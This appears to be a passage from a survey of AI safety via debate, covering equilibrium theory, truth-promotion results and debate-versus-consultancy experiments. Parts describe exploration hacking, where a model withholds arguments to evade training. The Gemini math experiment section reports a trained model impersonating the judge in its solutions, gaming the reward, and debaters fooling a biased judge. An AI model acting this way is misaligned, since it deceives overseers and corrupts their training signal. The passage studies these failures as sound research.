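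The pattern continues for larger groups. With an odd number of debaters, a tie is impossible and their slight preference decides the outcome. With an even number, the outcome depends on whether the truth is easier or harder to support. Sornwanee proves both the case above and the opposite case, in which the truth is harder to support but the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right. In the opposite case, an odd number gives the truth and an even number gives falsehoods.

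The payoffs aren't zero-sum, because the preference about the judge gives all debaters a small gain or loss together. Even exactly zero-sum payoffs wouldn't restore the guarantee for three players, because two of them can gain at the third's expense and the game needn't have a single value.

The model is simple: the judge can't check anything, and the debaters can always find more evidence for either answer. Still, the model gives a reason to be cautious about adding a third debater, since the result could then depend on a preference too small to measure.

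### Reaching the equilibrium

All these results describe optimal play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if every equilibrium of its game leads Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. Meeting this criterion does not guarantee correct answers from models that are far from equilibrium.

In feature debate, small mistakes in choosing an answer have little effect. If the debaters argue optimally and neither can gain more than 0.05 by changing its answer, both answers are at most 0.05 outside the interval. The effects of mistakes in arguing are harder to predict because these mistakes can change the verdicts themselves. Suppose Bob, who answered 0.5 about the lamp, always reveals a switch when he argues first. Alice then reveals the other one, and the verdict is 0. With her true answer of 0, she now gets +0.5 when she argues second and −0.5 when she argues first,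 so across the two orders she no longer loses by telling the truth. Other mistakes in arguing could instead make telling the truth less rewarding.

A standard way to approach an equilibrium is to play the game many times and learn from the results. A player's external regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned over all the rounds and what the player actually earned. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret shrinks towards zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Their current strategies may keep cycling, however, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a developer would normally use the latest version of a model instead of an average of all versions.

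Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* whether this is feasible when each action is a piece of text. With *N* possible actions and *T* rounds, good methods have a total regret of about √(*T* ln *N*). If a statement is a string of 1,000 bits, *N* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ but ln *N* is only 693, so about 280,000 rounds would reduce the average regret to roughly 0.05 (ignoring constants). But ordinary methods consider every possible action in every round, which is infeasible with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ actions.

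They therefore assume an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to everything the opponent has done so far. Even a perfect oracle isn't enough in general, because efficient methods that use it can still have a regret that grows with √*N*. If the oracle adds random noise to the possible rewards before choosing, the player becomes harder to predict, and calling the oracle once per round achieves the much lower regret of about √(*T* ln *N*). This approach assumes that the oracle can search through all the sentences, so in debate it would have to be a language model that reliably finds the best argument.

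The safety case sketch by UK AISI lists three things a developer would have to show. First, a pair of models that runs on a realistic amount of computation must exist close to a global equilibrium, meaning that no change in strategy, however large, would help either side much. Second, training must have settled at a local equilibrium, where small changes in strategy no longer help either side. Third, this local equilibrium must be close to a global one. Diminishing returns from further training are evidence that training has settled, but they can't rule out a much better strategy that neither model has tried. The team notes that equilibria of simple games that fit in a table can be computed quickly, but treats this as only weak evidence because debate isn't such a game.

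The team worries most about exploration hacking, where a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, Bob might never use a good counterargument because he doesn't want people to know about it. The scores would then look stable even though a better reply existed. Zero-sum scoring would reward Bob for using the argument, but training can only reward what he tries.

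UK AISI suggests training Bob further while keeping Alice fixed. If her reward barely falls, the team would take this as evidence against exploration hacking. But if Bob was withholding an argument before, he may keep withholding it during the extra training, so the test is more convincing if that training starts from a different model or uses a method that forces Bob to try unfamiliar arguments.

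## When optimal play yields the true answer

Even debaters who play perfectly can give a wrong answer. In the lamp example from the previous section, both debaters knew that the lamp was off, yet their optimal answers ranged from 0.18 to 0.9. Kovařík and Carey therefore measure a debate by how far optimal answers can be from the truth.

### Truth-promotion

Their definition comes in three versions, where ε is an error of 0 or more:

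- A debate is ε-truth-promoting in a world *w* if, in that world, no equilibrium can produce an outcome with a debate error above ε.
- It is ε-truth-promoting if this holds in every world that the prior allows.
- It is ε-truth-promoting in expectation if the average debate error is at most ε at every equilibrium. The average covers all worlds, weighted by their probabilities, and any chance events in the debate.

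If ε is 0, the debate is simply truth-promoting.

A lamp with two switches shows how much the worst case and the average can differ. Each switch is up with probability 0.1, and the lamp is on if exactly one is up. Each side makes one argument.

| World | Probability | True answer | Optimal answers | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switches down | 0.81 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One up, one down | 0.18 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
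| Both switches up | 0.01 | 0 | 0.18 to 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the worst case the error is 0.9, but the average is at most 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.11. A designer who cares about the average might accept this debate, but not one who fears what happens in the rare world. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar average, taken over questions instead of worlds, when they require Alice to answer almost all questions correctly at every equilibrium.

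### Why counting wins is misleading

A simpler measure would be the share of debates that the true answer wins against a randomly chosen rival. If the true answer beats every rival, a debater who gives any other answer loses to an opponent who tells the truth, so telling the truth is the only equilibrium.

Optimal play can yield a wrong answer even when the true answer would win almost all of its debates. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong answers, and the true answer beats 999 of them. The remaining one beats every other answer, including the true one. Optimal debaters then always give that wrong answer, even though the true answer wins 99.9% of its debates.

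The share can also understate how often optimal play yields the right answer. In the earlier example of circular preferences, Bali beats Alaska, Alaska beats Crete and Crete beats Bali. Suppose that Alaska is the right answer, that the first two margins are only 0.02 each, and that Crete beats Bali by 0.8. Alaska beats only one of its two rivals. But Bali, which beats Alaska, is a risky choice because it loses badly to Crete. At equilibrium, each debater picks Alaska about 95% of the time.

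Kovařík has also measured this with the truth-promotion likelihood, the probability that a debater picks the true answer at a randomly chosen equilibrium. It is 0 in the example with 1,000 wrong answers and 95% in the circular one. The circular debate still fails the stricter criterion of worst-case truth-promotion, because Bali sometimes wins.

The likelihood is less useful for numerical answers because it counts only exactly correct answers. Suppose debaters answer in steps of 0.01, the truth is 0.50, and the optimal answers are 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54. The likelihood is only 20%, although no optimal answer is off by more than 0.04.

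### How many arguments are enough

In feature debate, where debaters can only reveal facts, Kovařík and Carey prove that *N* arguments per side are enough for optimal play to yield the true answer if the function *f* depends on at most *N* facts. The proof uses the result from the previous section that the optimal answers lie between two verdicts, *l* and *h*, one for each speaking order.

- With *N* arguments, either debater can reveal every relevant fact without any help. The judge then knows *f*(*w*), so the verdict is *f*(*w*).
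- The debater who wants a high verdict can therefore make sure that it is at least *f*(*w*). The debater who wants a low verdict can make sure that it is at most *f*(*w*).
- This holds whoever speaks first, so *l* and *h* both equal *f*(*w*), and the true answer is the only optimal one.

Nothing in the proof depends on which world it is, so the debate is truth-promoting.

Kovařík and Carey show that one more relevant fact can keep optimal play from yielding the true answer. If *f* depends on *N* + 1 facts, the error can be 1, the maximum. For other questions that depend on *N* + 1 facts, the error averages 1/2, no better than always answering 0.5 to a yes/no question.

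### What shorter debates do

Suppose that every fact is true or false with equal probability, like a fair coin. The table gives the judge's verdict after optimal arguments.

| | *N* = 1 | *N* = 2 | *N* = 3 | *N* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of four facts, all true (true answer 1) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Majority of three facts, two true (true answer 1) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of four facts, all true (true answer 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

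Suppose the question asks for the AND of several facts, and Alice reveals one true fact per turn while Bob talks about something irrelevant. At *N* = 2, two facts are still unknown to the judge, who therefore gives "yes" a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Both debaters should then answer 1/4, although they know that the answer is 1.

With majority and *N* = 1, Alice reveals a true fact and Bob reveals the false one, so the verdict depends on a coin the judge hasn't seen. At *N* = 2, one argument fewer than the general result requires, Alice reveals both true facts and the last coin no longer matters. For a yes/no question, the side with the right answer only needs to be able to prove it within *N* arguments, and two facts are enough to prove a majority of three.

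Parity has no such shortcut, because the judge's verdict stays at 1/2 until every relevant fact has been revealed. The debater who would lose if the truth came out never reveals a relevant fact, so the other has to reveal all of them alone. With four facts to reveal, the verdict therefore stays at 1/2 even at *N* = 3, although the two debaters have six arguments between them.

AND does better than parity on average, although the two look equally bad at *N* = 3 in this table. If any of the four facts is false, Bob can reveal it and the AND debate immediately gives the right answer.

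| | Largest error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| AND of four facts, *N* = 3 | 1/2 | 1/32 |
| Majority of three facts, *N* = 1 | 1/2 | 7/16 |
| Parity of four facts, *N* = 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

(Kovařík and Carey get an error of 1 for AND with one argument too few because their proof uses different facts. Each can have any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and AND requires each to be exactly 1. The judge gives this a probability of 0 until the last fact is out. With true-or-false facts, one can get close to the same result by making each fact unlikely. If each is true with probability 0.01, the verdict at *N* = 3 is 0.01.)

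### Long cases, swings and stalling

Kovařík and Carey use such questions to represent failures of realistic debates. AND represents questions where one side needs a much longer case than the other. For example, Alice might have to go through every part of a piece of software to show that it has no security holes, while Bob would need only one hole to refute her. Equal speaking time is unfair to Alice here. A designer who knows that the rule is AND could give the "yes" side four arguments and the "no" side one. This settles the question in all 16 possible worlds without the designer having to know which side is right.

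Parity represents debates whose outcome is uncertain until the end. If true facts are unlikely, the judge's probability can swing widely. Suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of its four switches are up, and each switch is up with probability 5%. All four are up, so the lamp is off. As the debaters reveal the switches one by one, the judge's probability that the lamp is on goes from 17% to 86%, 10%, 95% and finally 0%. After three switches, the judge is almost certain of the wrong answer. With two arguments per side, the optimal answers range from about 0.10 to 0.86, and the debater who argues second benefits.

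A debater can also stall, as when Bob brought up the pilots' strike and Alice had to use a turn on the other airline. Kovařík and Carey build such problems into a question with a function *S*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the problem and *y* is the solution. *S* is 0 if *x* = 1 and *y* ≠ 1, and 1 otherwise. They replace the original question *f* with *f* × *S*, so an unsolved problem makes the answer 0.

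Suppose that the strike and the solution each have a probability of 1%, independently. Before anyone mentions them, the judge is 99% sure that *S* is 1, so these possibilities hardly affect the verdict. When Bob reveals the strike, the judge's confidence drops to 1%. When Alice replies with the solution, it rises to 100%, slightly above the initial 99%.

Alice needs even more arguments if a question contains several problems or a solution has several parts. Suppose the trip itself depends on two facts, and there are three possible problems, each with a two-part solution. Alice needs 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 arguments to make the judge certain, while Bob can raise all the problems with three arguments.

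Such stalling should do little harm on average, because a strike and its solution occur together in only one world in 10,000. But this assumes that the judge's probabilities are right. If solutions are common but the judge thinks they are rare, Bob can stall in many ordinary debates.

### A judge who reads more into the arguments

Some of these failures occur because debaters in feature debate can say very little and the judge takes what they say literally. Suppose instead that a debater who answers "no" to an AND question has to name a false fact. The judge checks that fact and the debate ends, however many facts there are. If Bob fails to name a false fact, his failure now counts as evidence, whereas the judge in feature debate ignores it.

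This works for any question built from ANDs and ORs. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the debaters start from the whole question and work down to a single fact. At each AND, the debater who says "no" picks a part they claim is false, and at each OR, the debater who says "yes" picks a part they claim is true. The debater with the right answer always has a suitable part to pick on their own turn, and otherwise can wait for the opponent to pick a bad one. With ten levels of two-part ANDs and ORs, the judge reads ten choices and one fact. Parity also becomes easy once debaters can make claims about intermediate results, as they did for the lamp with 1,024 switches, which would take 1,024 arguments per side in feature debate.

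A judge can do better even if debaters may only reveal facts. *Debates and Decisions*, by the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), studies a debate in which the side supported by most of five facts is right, but the judge can hear only two of them. Each fact supports one of the two debaters, who can't lie and can reveal only facts that support their own side. If each debater reveals one fact and the judge takes them at face value, the debate is a tie in 30 of the 32 possible worlds, those where both debaters have something to reveal. Guessing in those worlds gives 15 mistakes on average.

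Suppose instead that only Alice speaks, and that she wins if she reveals any two facts in her favour. The judge then makes ten mistakes, one for each world where exactly two facts support her. The judge makes fewer mistakes if the facts are split into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and Alice must reveal two facts in her favour from the same group. If at least three facts support her, two of them must be in the same group, so she still wins whenever she should. If exactly two support her, she wins wrongly only when both are in the same group, which happens in four of the ten worlds.

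The best possible rule makes three mistakes. Alice reveals one fact, and Bob has to answer with a particular kind of fact, which depends on hers. If she reveals fact 1, for example, only fact 2 is a good enough reply. If she reveals fact 3, only fact 4 is. So fact 1 beats fact 3 if Alice mentions it first, and fact 3 beats fact 1 if she mentions that first, although both facts carry the same weight. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule has this odd feature. (If both debaters have to reveal their facts simultaneously, the minimum is five mistakes.)

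These rules work because a debater with more supporting facts can more easily meet an arbitrary requirement. Heckett and Conitzer develop this idea much further. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether minimum wage increases have been associated with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 historical examples supporting their side and the other has eight, but each may present only four. The politician can verify all eight examples presented and still not know which economist has more.

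The politician randomly picks about 0.45% of all possible sets of four examples for each side and announces in advance that these are the winning sets. The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets, about 162 of them winning. The economist with eight can form only 70, and usually none of them is a winning set. If both sides present a winning set, the politician chooses between them using a table of coin flips, also announced in advance. The better-supported economist can almost always find a set that beats the opponent's. Heckett and Conitzer show that such a rule picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

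This requires the economists to know each other's examples. If they don't, the politician can announce a random ranking of all the sets for both sides and choose whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The wrong side then wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. Both rules depend on how many arguments a side has, so they help only if the right side has more. Four examples per side is also much simpler than a debate in ordinary language, where nobody can list the possible arguments in advance. Even with a complete list, determining whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

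### Independent evidence

Feature debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, whose log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) add up as in the earlier hotel example. This time the logarithms are natural, so a total of *s* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)).

Suppose the judge starts with even odds (log-odds of 0) that a hotel is good. Three facts support this, with strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5, and two count against it, with strengths of 1.5 and 1. Each debater reveals the strongest remaining fact for their own side, or something irrelevant when none are left.

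| *N* | For | Against | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 + 1 | 1.5 + 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2 + 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 + 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

The question is how likely the hotel is to be good given all the evidence, so the true answer is 0.73 even if the hotel turns out to be bad. Even the shortest debate is off by only 0.11.

The speaking order makes no difference, because neither debater gains by reacting to the other. So *l* and *h* are equal, and there is exactly one optimal answer for each length. Its error, measured in log-odds, is the difference between the total weights of the two sides' unused facts. At *N* = 1, the unused facts total 1.5 for the hotel and 1 against it, so the error is 0.5.

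This difference can be large if one side has a few strong points and the other has many weak ones. Suppose one fact of strength 2 counts against the hotel and ten facts of strength 0.5 count for it. The true answer is 0.95, but the verdict is 0.18 at *N* = 1 and only 0.5 at *N* = 4. Independence removes the swings and the stalling, but one side may still need a longer case.

If debaters reveal their strongest facts first, the judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose Alice answers "yes", Bob answers "no" and each has five facts to reveal. After two rounds, Alice has revealed facts of strength 3 and 2, and Bob has revealed facts of strength 1 and 0.5. Alice leads by 3.5. None of Bob's three remaining facts can be stronger than 0.5, so he can't catch up. The protocol would have to require this order, because debaters have no reason to follow it when it doesn't affect the final verdict.

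The same idea limits how wrong the verdict can be. In the example with five facts, suppose the judge stops at *N* = 2 and knows that only one relevant fact is missing. The weakest fact on either side had a strength of 1, so the missing fact can move the log-odds from 0.5 to somewhere between −0.5 and 1.5. The true answer must therefore be between 0.38 and 0.82.

### Facts revealed one digit at a time

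Kovařík and Carey also prove a result for debates where each argument reveals only the next binary digit of a fact. A question may depend on infinitely many facts, but their importance has to fall quickly. Changing fact 1 can change the answer by at most *L*/2, changing fact 2 by at most *L*/4, changing fact 3 by at most *L*/8, and so on. Smaller changes in a fact have proportionally smaller effects. (*L* is therefore the most that the answer can vary between any two worlds.)

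Suppose a debater with 15 arguments reveals five digits of fact 1, four of fact 2, three of fact 3, two of fact 4 and one of fact 5. The judge then knows fact 1 to within 1/32. Since fact 1 has a weight of *L*/2, its unrevealed digits can change the answer by up to *L*/64. The same is true of facts 2 to 5, because the weight halves and the uncertainty doubles from each fact to the next. All the later facts together can change the answer by up to *L*/32, so the total possible change is 7*L*/64, or about 0.11*L*.

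In general, a debater with *n*(*n* + 1)/2 arguments can reduce the uncertainty to

*L*(*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1).

Either debater can do this alone, whatever the opponent reveals. So neither can push the verdict further than this from the truth, and the debate error is at most that distance.

| *n* | Arguments per side | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75*L* |
| 3 | 6 | 0.31*L* |
| 5 | 15 | 0.11*L* |
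| 10 | 55 | 0.006*L* |

The paper states a simpler bound of *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. For small *N*, this bound doesn't follow from the proof, because the last step replaces (*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1) with 1/2^*n*, which is smaller. With 16 arguments per side, for example, the printed bound is about 0.06*L*, but the reasoning above gives only 0.11*L*. The mistake doesn't matter in long debates, because from *N* = 66 onwards *n* is far enough above √*N* for the printed bound to hold.

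Unlike the result for *N* relevant facts, this one gives approximately correct answers long before the judge knows everything. But the designer needs to know how quickly the facts decline in importance. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates have facts that decline in this way.

### What the results assume

All these results assume that debaters state only true facts. In feature debate, the truth affects the game only by determining which facts the debaters can reveal. If they could say anything and nobody could check it, they could make the same statements in every world, with the same effects on the judge. They could then play the same optimal strategy in every world and give the same answer, which can't always be right. Truth-promotion depends on the worst equilibrium, so this possibility matters even if better equilibria exist. The babbling equilibrium in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent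 Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* matters for the same reason, because that paper's guarantee also depends on the worst equilibrium. Better equilibria may exist there too, but competition alone doesn't lead the debaters to them.

The judge's prior matters less if the debate is long enough. With AND, a judge who gives each of the four facts only a 1% chance of being true still reaches the right verdict once Alice has revealed all four. In shorter debates, the verdict depends on the prior, so the debaters must know it to choose good answers and arguments. With independent evidence, the prior can still affect the verdict after the judge has heard everything, because the starting odds remain part of the total.

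The debaters must also know the facts. Suppose all four facts in an AND question are true, but Alice knows only facts 1 and 2 and Bob knows only facts 3 and 4. Bob is arguing for "no" and doesn't reveal the two he knows, so the verdict stays at 1/4 however long they argue. The shortcut of making Bob name a false fact also fails if he can't tell which one is false. AND is therefore the easiest rule for informed debaters but one of the hardest in Li and colleagues' protocol, where Bob may have to guess. Obfuscated arguments rely on the same kind of ignorance.

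Finally, the debaters must play optimally. Kovařík and Carey expect that a stronger debater will sometimes win with the worse answer, and that a losing debater may complicate the debate to make the result more random, as people do in Go. Optimal play is also hard to learn when debaters don't know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* constructs cases where two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

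## What happened when the game was played

The theory describes optimal debaters and judges whose behaviour is fully specified. Experiments replace them with search programs, neural networks and people. To test the game's structure, an experiment has to compare two versions that differ only in their rules, using a judge suited to both. Otherwise, the result may only show that one judge is easy to fool.

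### Fixing the answers in advance

The digit game, the first such experiment, used pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. They then used this network as the judge, without further training. One debater had to be honest and the other had to lie. A search program chose each of their moves by trying 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would react.

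The table shows how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Liar can adapt its digit | Liar fixes its digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

With six pixels, the average was 74.4% when the liar could adapt and 88.9% when it had to commit to a digit. With four pixels, the averages were 59.7% and 85.2%. When the liar had to commit, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the honest debater had to win all nine.

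The last two columns differ only in a rule about answers, so the gain of 14.5 or 25.5 points is evidence about the game's structure. The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% is harder to interpret because the comparison is between carefully chosen pixels and random ones. A single adviser might also have chosen better pixels than a random selection.

Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that weren't black, so an honest debater couldn't show a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

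### Stronger and weaker debaters

In 2019, another team repeated the game with debaters of different strengths, from ones that moved at random to ones that tried up to 100,000 continuations per move. The honest side won more often when the debaters could reveal more pixels (up to ten). Among weak debaters, the second mover had a large advantage, but it mostly disappeared as the debaters got stronger. The team suspected that planning was easier for the search program when fewer moves remained. In feature debate, by contrast, the advantage of arguing second can remain even under optimal play.

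The team also tried Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and the honest debater won somewhat less often. These pictures have more nonblack pixels, so the debaters had about ten times as many moves to consider at each step. The team tested its strongest debaters on only 100 pictures, too few to measure small differences.

Finally, AI Safety via Debate used debates to train a second network that saw whole digits but never the correct labels. The network guessed a digit, debaters argued about the guess, and the network learned from the guess only if that guess won. Its accuracy was well above the honest side's win rate in the same debates, probably because some of the wrong verdicts cancelled out. But the debaters were weak, and the judge had learned from correct labels.

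### Taking away the opponent

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In some versions the judge can ask questions. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to imitate ordinary training on human feedback, where a person evaluates one system's output without hearing from an opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces the consultancy baseline to a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues. Many of the human judges' errors in that study happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

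The judge's accuracy in consultancy depends on how the consultant gets its answer. Suppose a judge believes the consultant 90% of the time, whatever it argues. If the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of cases. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 80% of the time, the same judge is right in 74% of cases. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an early experiment whose AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, and debate can easily look good compared with a consultancy like that.

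An August 2026 study repeated the digit game, using consultancy as the baseline for debate. It divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. Alice named what the picture showed. In consultancy she chose all four cells, while in debate she and Bob chose two each. The pictures came from collections of digits, clothing, and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles). The researchers also made a harder, "whitened" version of each collection by removing the simplest statistical differences between the classes.

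They measured two kinds of accuracy:

- **Selection accuracy** is how often Alice names the right class.
- **Judge accuracy** is how often the judge's own top choice is right after seeing the evidence.

If debate is only a way to train Alice, selection accuracy matters more, because people will use her answer without holding a debate.

### A frozen judge

In the first half of the study, the judge was a small network trained on random cells and then frozen. It received neither Alice's answer nor any information that the cells had been chosen. Under the asymmetric rule, Bob tried only to lower the judge's confidence in Alice's answer. The debaters' moves came from an exact search of the whole game tree. To weaken a player, the researchers had it choose at random among its best few moves or its best few hundred.

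The weakest possible consultant shows random cells, but it names the class that the judge rates highest on average over all 58,905 ways to choose four cells. Averaging cancels out many of the judge's errors. On ordinary digits, the judge is right 60.6% of the time from one random set of cells, while this consultant is right 93.5% of the time.

The table shows selection accuracy in percent, with debates of four turns. In the "best debate" column, both players have the same strength, whichever worked best.

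| Pictures | Random evidence | Perfect consultant | Perfect debaters | Best debate | Network that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 |
| Clothing | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 97.0 |
| Photographs | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.4 | 70.9 |
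| Photographs, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 69.6 |

The perfect consultant did worse than the random one on every collection because it found the rare sets of cells that made the judge confident in a wrong class. In debate, Bob chose half the cells, so Alice couldn't assemble such a set, and this prevented most of the damage. Debate therefore resisted over-optimisation much better than consultancy.

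Debate barely beat random evidence. Even at the best strength, the gain was 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on ordinary digits, and less than one point on the other four collections. Much larger gains were possible, because when someone who knows the answer chooses the four cells to help the judge, the judge does almost as well as a network that sees the whole picture. The researchers concluded that Bob mostly held back Alice's search for the judge's weaknesses.

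A stronger Bob made Alice's answers slightly more honest on nearly all the collections, but he also made the judge less accurate because he chose cells to mislead it.

These results depend heavily on the judge and the pictures. The judge treated the cells as a random sample, even though two opponents had chosen them. Random evidence is also unusually informative in small pictures, whereas random lines from a book would rarely answer a specific question about it.

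### A judge trained on the game

In the second half of the study, the judges learned from the cells the players chose. After each step, the players adapted to the updated judge. An exact search would have been too slow, so every protocol used a sample of 1,296 possible plays per picture.

Irving and colleagues had avoided training the judge together with the debaters, because joint training uses the true answers that debate is supposed to do without. The 2026 researchers agreed that joint training isn't a realistic way to use debate, but they wanted to know what happens when the judge understands how the evidence was chosen, as the theory assumes.

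They tested the asymmetric, symmetric and commit-last scoring rules, which differ in whether and when Bob has to name a class of his own. Each debate judge also had a shuffled control, a separate judge that saw the chosen cells in random order, with no information about which player had revealed each one. If the contest between the players helps the judge, the shuffled control should be less accurate.

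Here are the results in percent for ordinary digits and debates of two turns.

| | Selection accuracy, answers hidden | Judge accuracy, answers hidden | Shuffled control, answers hidden | Judge accuracy, answers visible | Shuffled control, answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | – | 95.8 | – | 94.4 | – |
| Asymmetric | 92.6 | 92.3 | 87.0 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Symmetric | 93.8 | 58.4 | 57.9 | 94.0 | 93.3 |
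| Commit-last | 88.1 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 93.8 |

When the judge couldn't see the players' answers, it did better if it knew which player had revealed each cell. Its score rose from 87.0% to 92.3% under the asymmetric rule, and slightly under the commit-last rule. The contest may not explain this, because the judge may have used the information only to work out which digit Alice had named.

Under the symmetric rule, the judge's accuracy fell to about what it was with randomly chosen cells, though Alice still usually named the right digit. Bob often copied her answer, and when he did, the choice of cells did not affect the score.

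When the judge could see the answers, it learned to accept Alice's most of the time, and judge accuracy matched selection accuracy almost exactly. It couldn't always accept her answer, because she could then have named any class. Through training on the true labels, it learned to reject claims that didn't fit the visible cells, so Alice usually did best to name the right class. The shuffled controls did about as well as the debate judges, so the judge gained little from information about which player had revealed which cell.

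No version of debate clearly beat consultancy with a trained judge. The largest advantage in the main experiment was 0.8 points, on whitened clothing. Four-turn debates were nearly always less accurate than two-turn debates, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this.

One judge design failed, in which the judge output only whether Alice's answer was correct instead of a probability for each class. With ten of the thirteen judges, Alice's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of chance, even though the judges' training scores kept improving. This may be because a judge could score well by labelling every answer wrong when Alice's answers nearly always were wrong.

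This half of the study is the better test of the game's structure, because the judge had learned to resist the players' tricks. The structure added almost nothing for these pictures. But the players could only show evidence. An argument can help a judge who has the evidence but lacks the time or skill to work out what it means, and this is the advantage the PSPACE theorem describes. The researchers tried a minimal form of argument by letting players attach a 0 or a 1 to each cell. The players mostly used these signals to repeat Alice's answer, which the judge could already see, and accuracy hardly changed.

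### Language models before 2026

Language models can make real arguments, but early attempts to train them for debate had little success. Anthropic (2023) trained a judge on questions with known answers, while the debaters learned by playing against copies of themselves. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), earlier training of this kind had not significantly increased judge accuracy.

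*Empirical Progress on Debate* used a calibrated judge in its own experiment to avoid the earlier problem with gullible judges. As the debaters got stronger, the judge did become more accurate in debate, but not significantly more accurate in consultancy.

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues let models choose which answer to defend. The judge accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though by less than in previous studies.

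All these experiments mainly measured the judge's verdicts. They left open whether training on those verdicts makes a model's own answers better.

### Training on the verdicts

In a 2026 mathematics experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

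They compared three ways of rewarding Alice's solutions. The judge could evaluate her solution alone, the judge could evaluate it along with Bob's criticism, or a program could compare her answer with the correct one. In the first two cases, the judge gave eight separate verdicts. Alice's reward was the share in her favour, and Bob got the rest.

| Reward for Alice | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
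|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge after Bob's criticism | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, gaining 2.1 of the 4.7 points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they warn that the calculation is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

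After the peak, Alice's accuracy levelled off with Bob but fell without him, even as her reward kept rising. This matters more than the peak itself because, where nobody knows the correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The quality of the verdicts explains part of the difference. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Accuracy can mislead because if 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and remained stable for much longer with him.

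Without Bob, Alice learned to add comments impersonating the judge or an opponent to her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. In debate, Alice didn't develop this trick, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

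Tricks like these may carry over easily to new problems. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, models rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones they had practised. The gap was smaller for models rewarded by the judge. One explanation is that the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A few problems on which the judge can be fooled might therefore teach a model to deceive it on the others too.

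In another test, Alice's instructions told her to give wrong answers. At first she did, and her solution sometimes even mentioned the instruction. But training rewarded correct answers more often, and her peak accuracy ended up close to normal. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a goal learned in training may be harder to remove than an instruction.

### When the critic fools the judge

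These gains depended on the word limit for Bob's criticisms, which the researchers set at 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. Without a limit, Bob soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long answers. That bias is a weakness of this judge, but Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads debaters to fool the judge by default.

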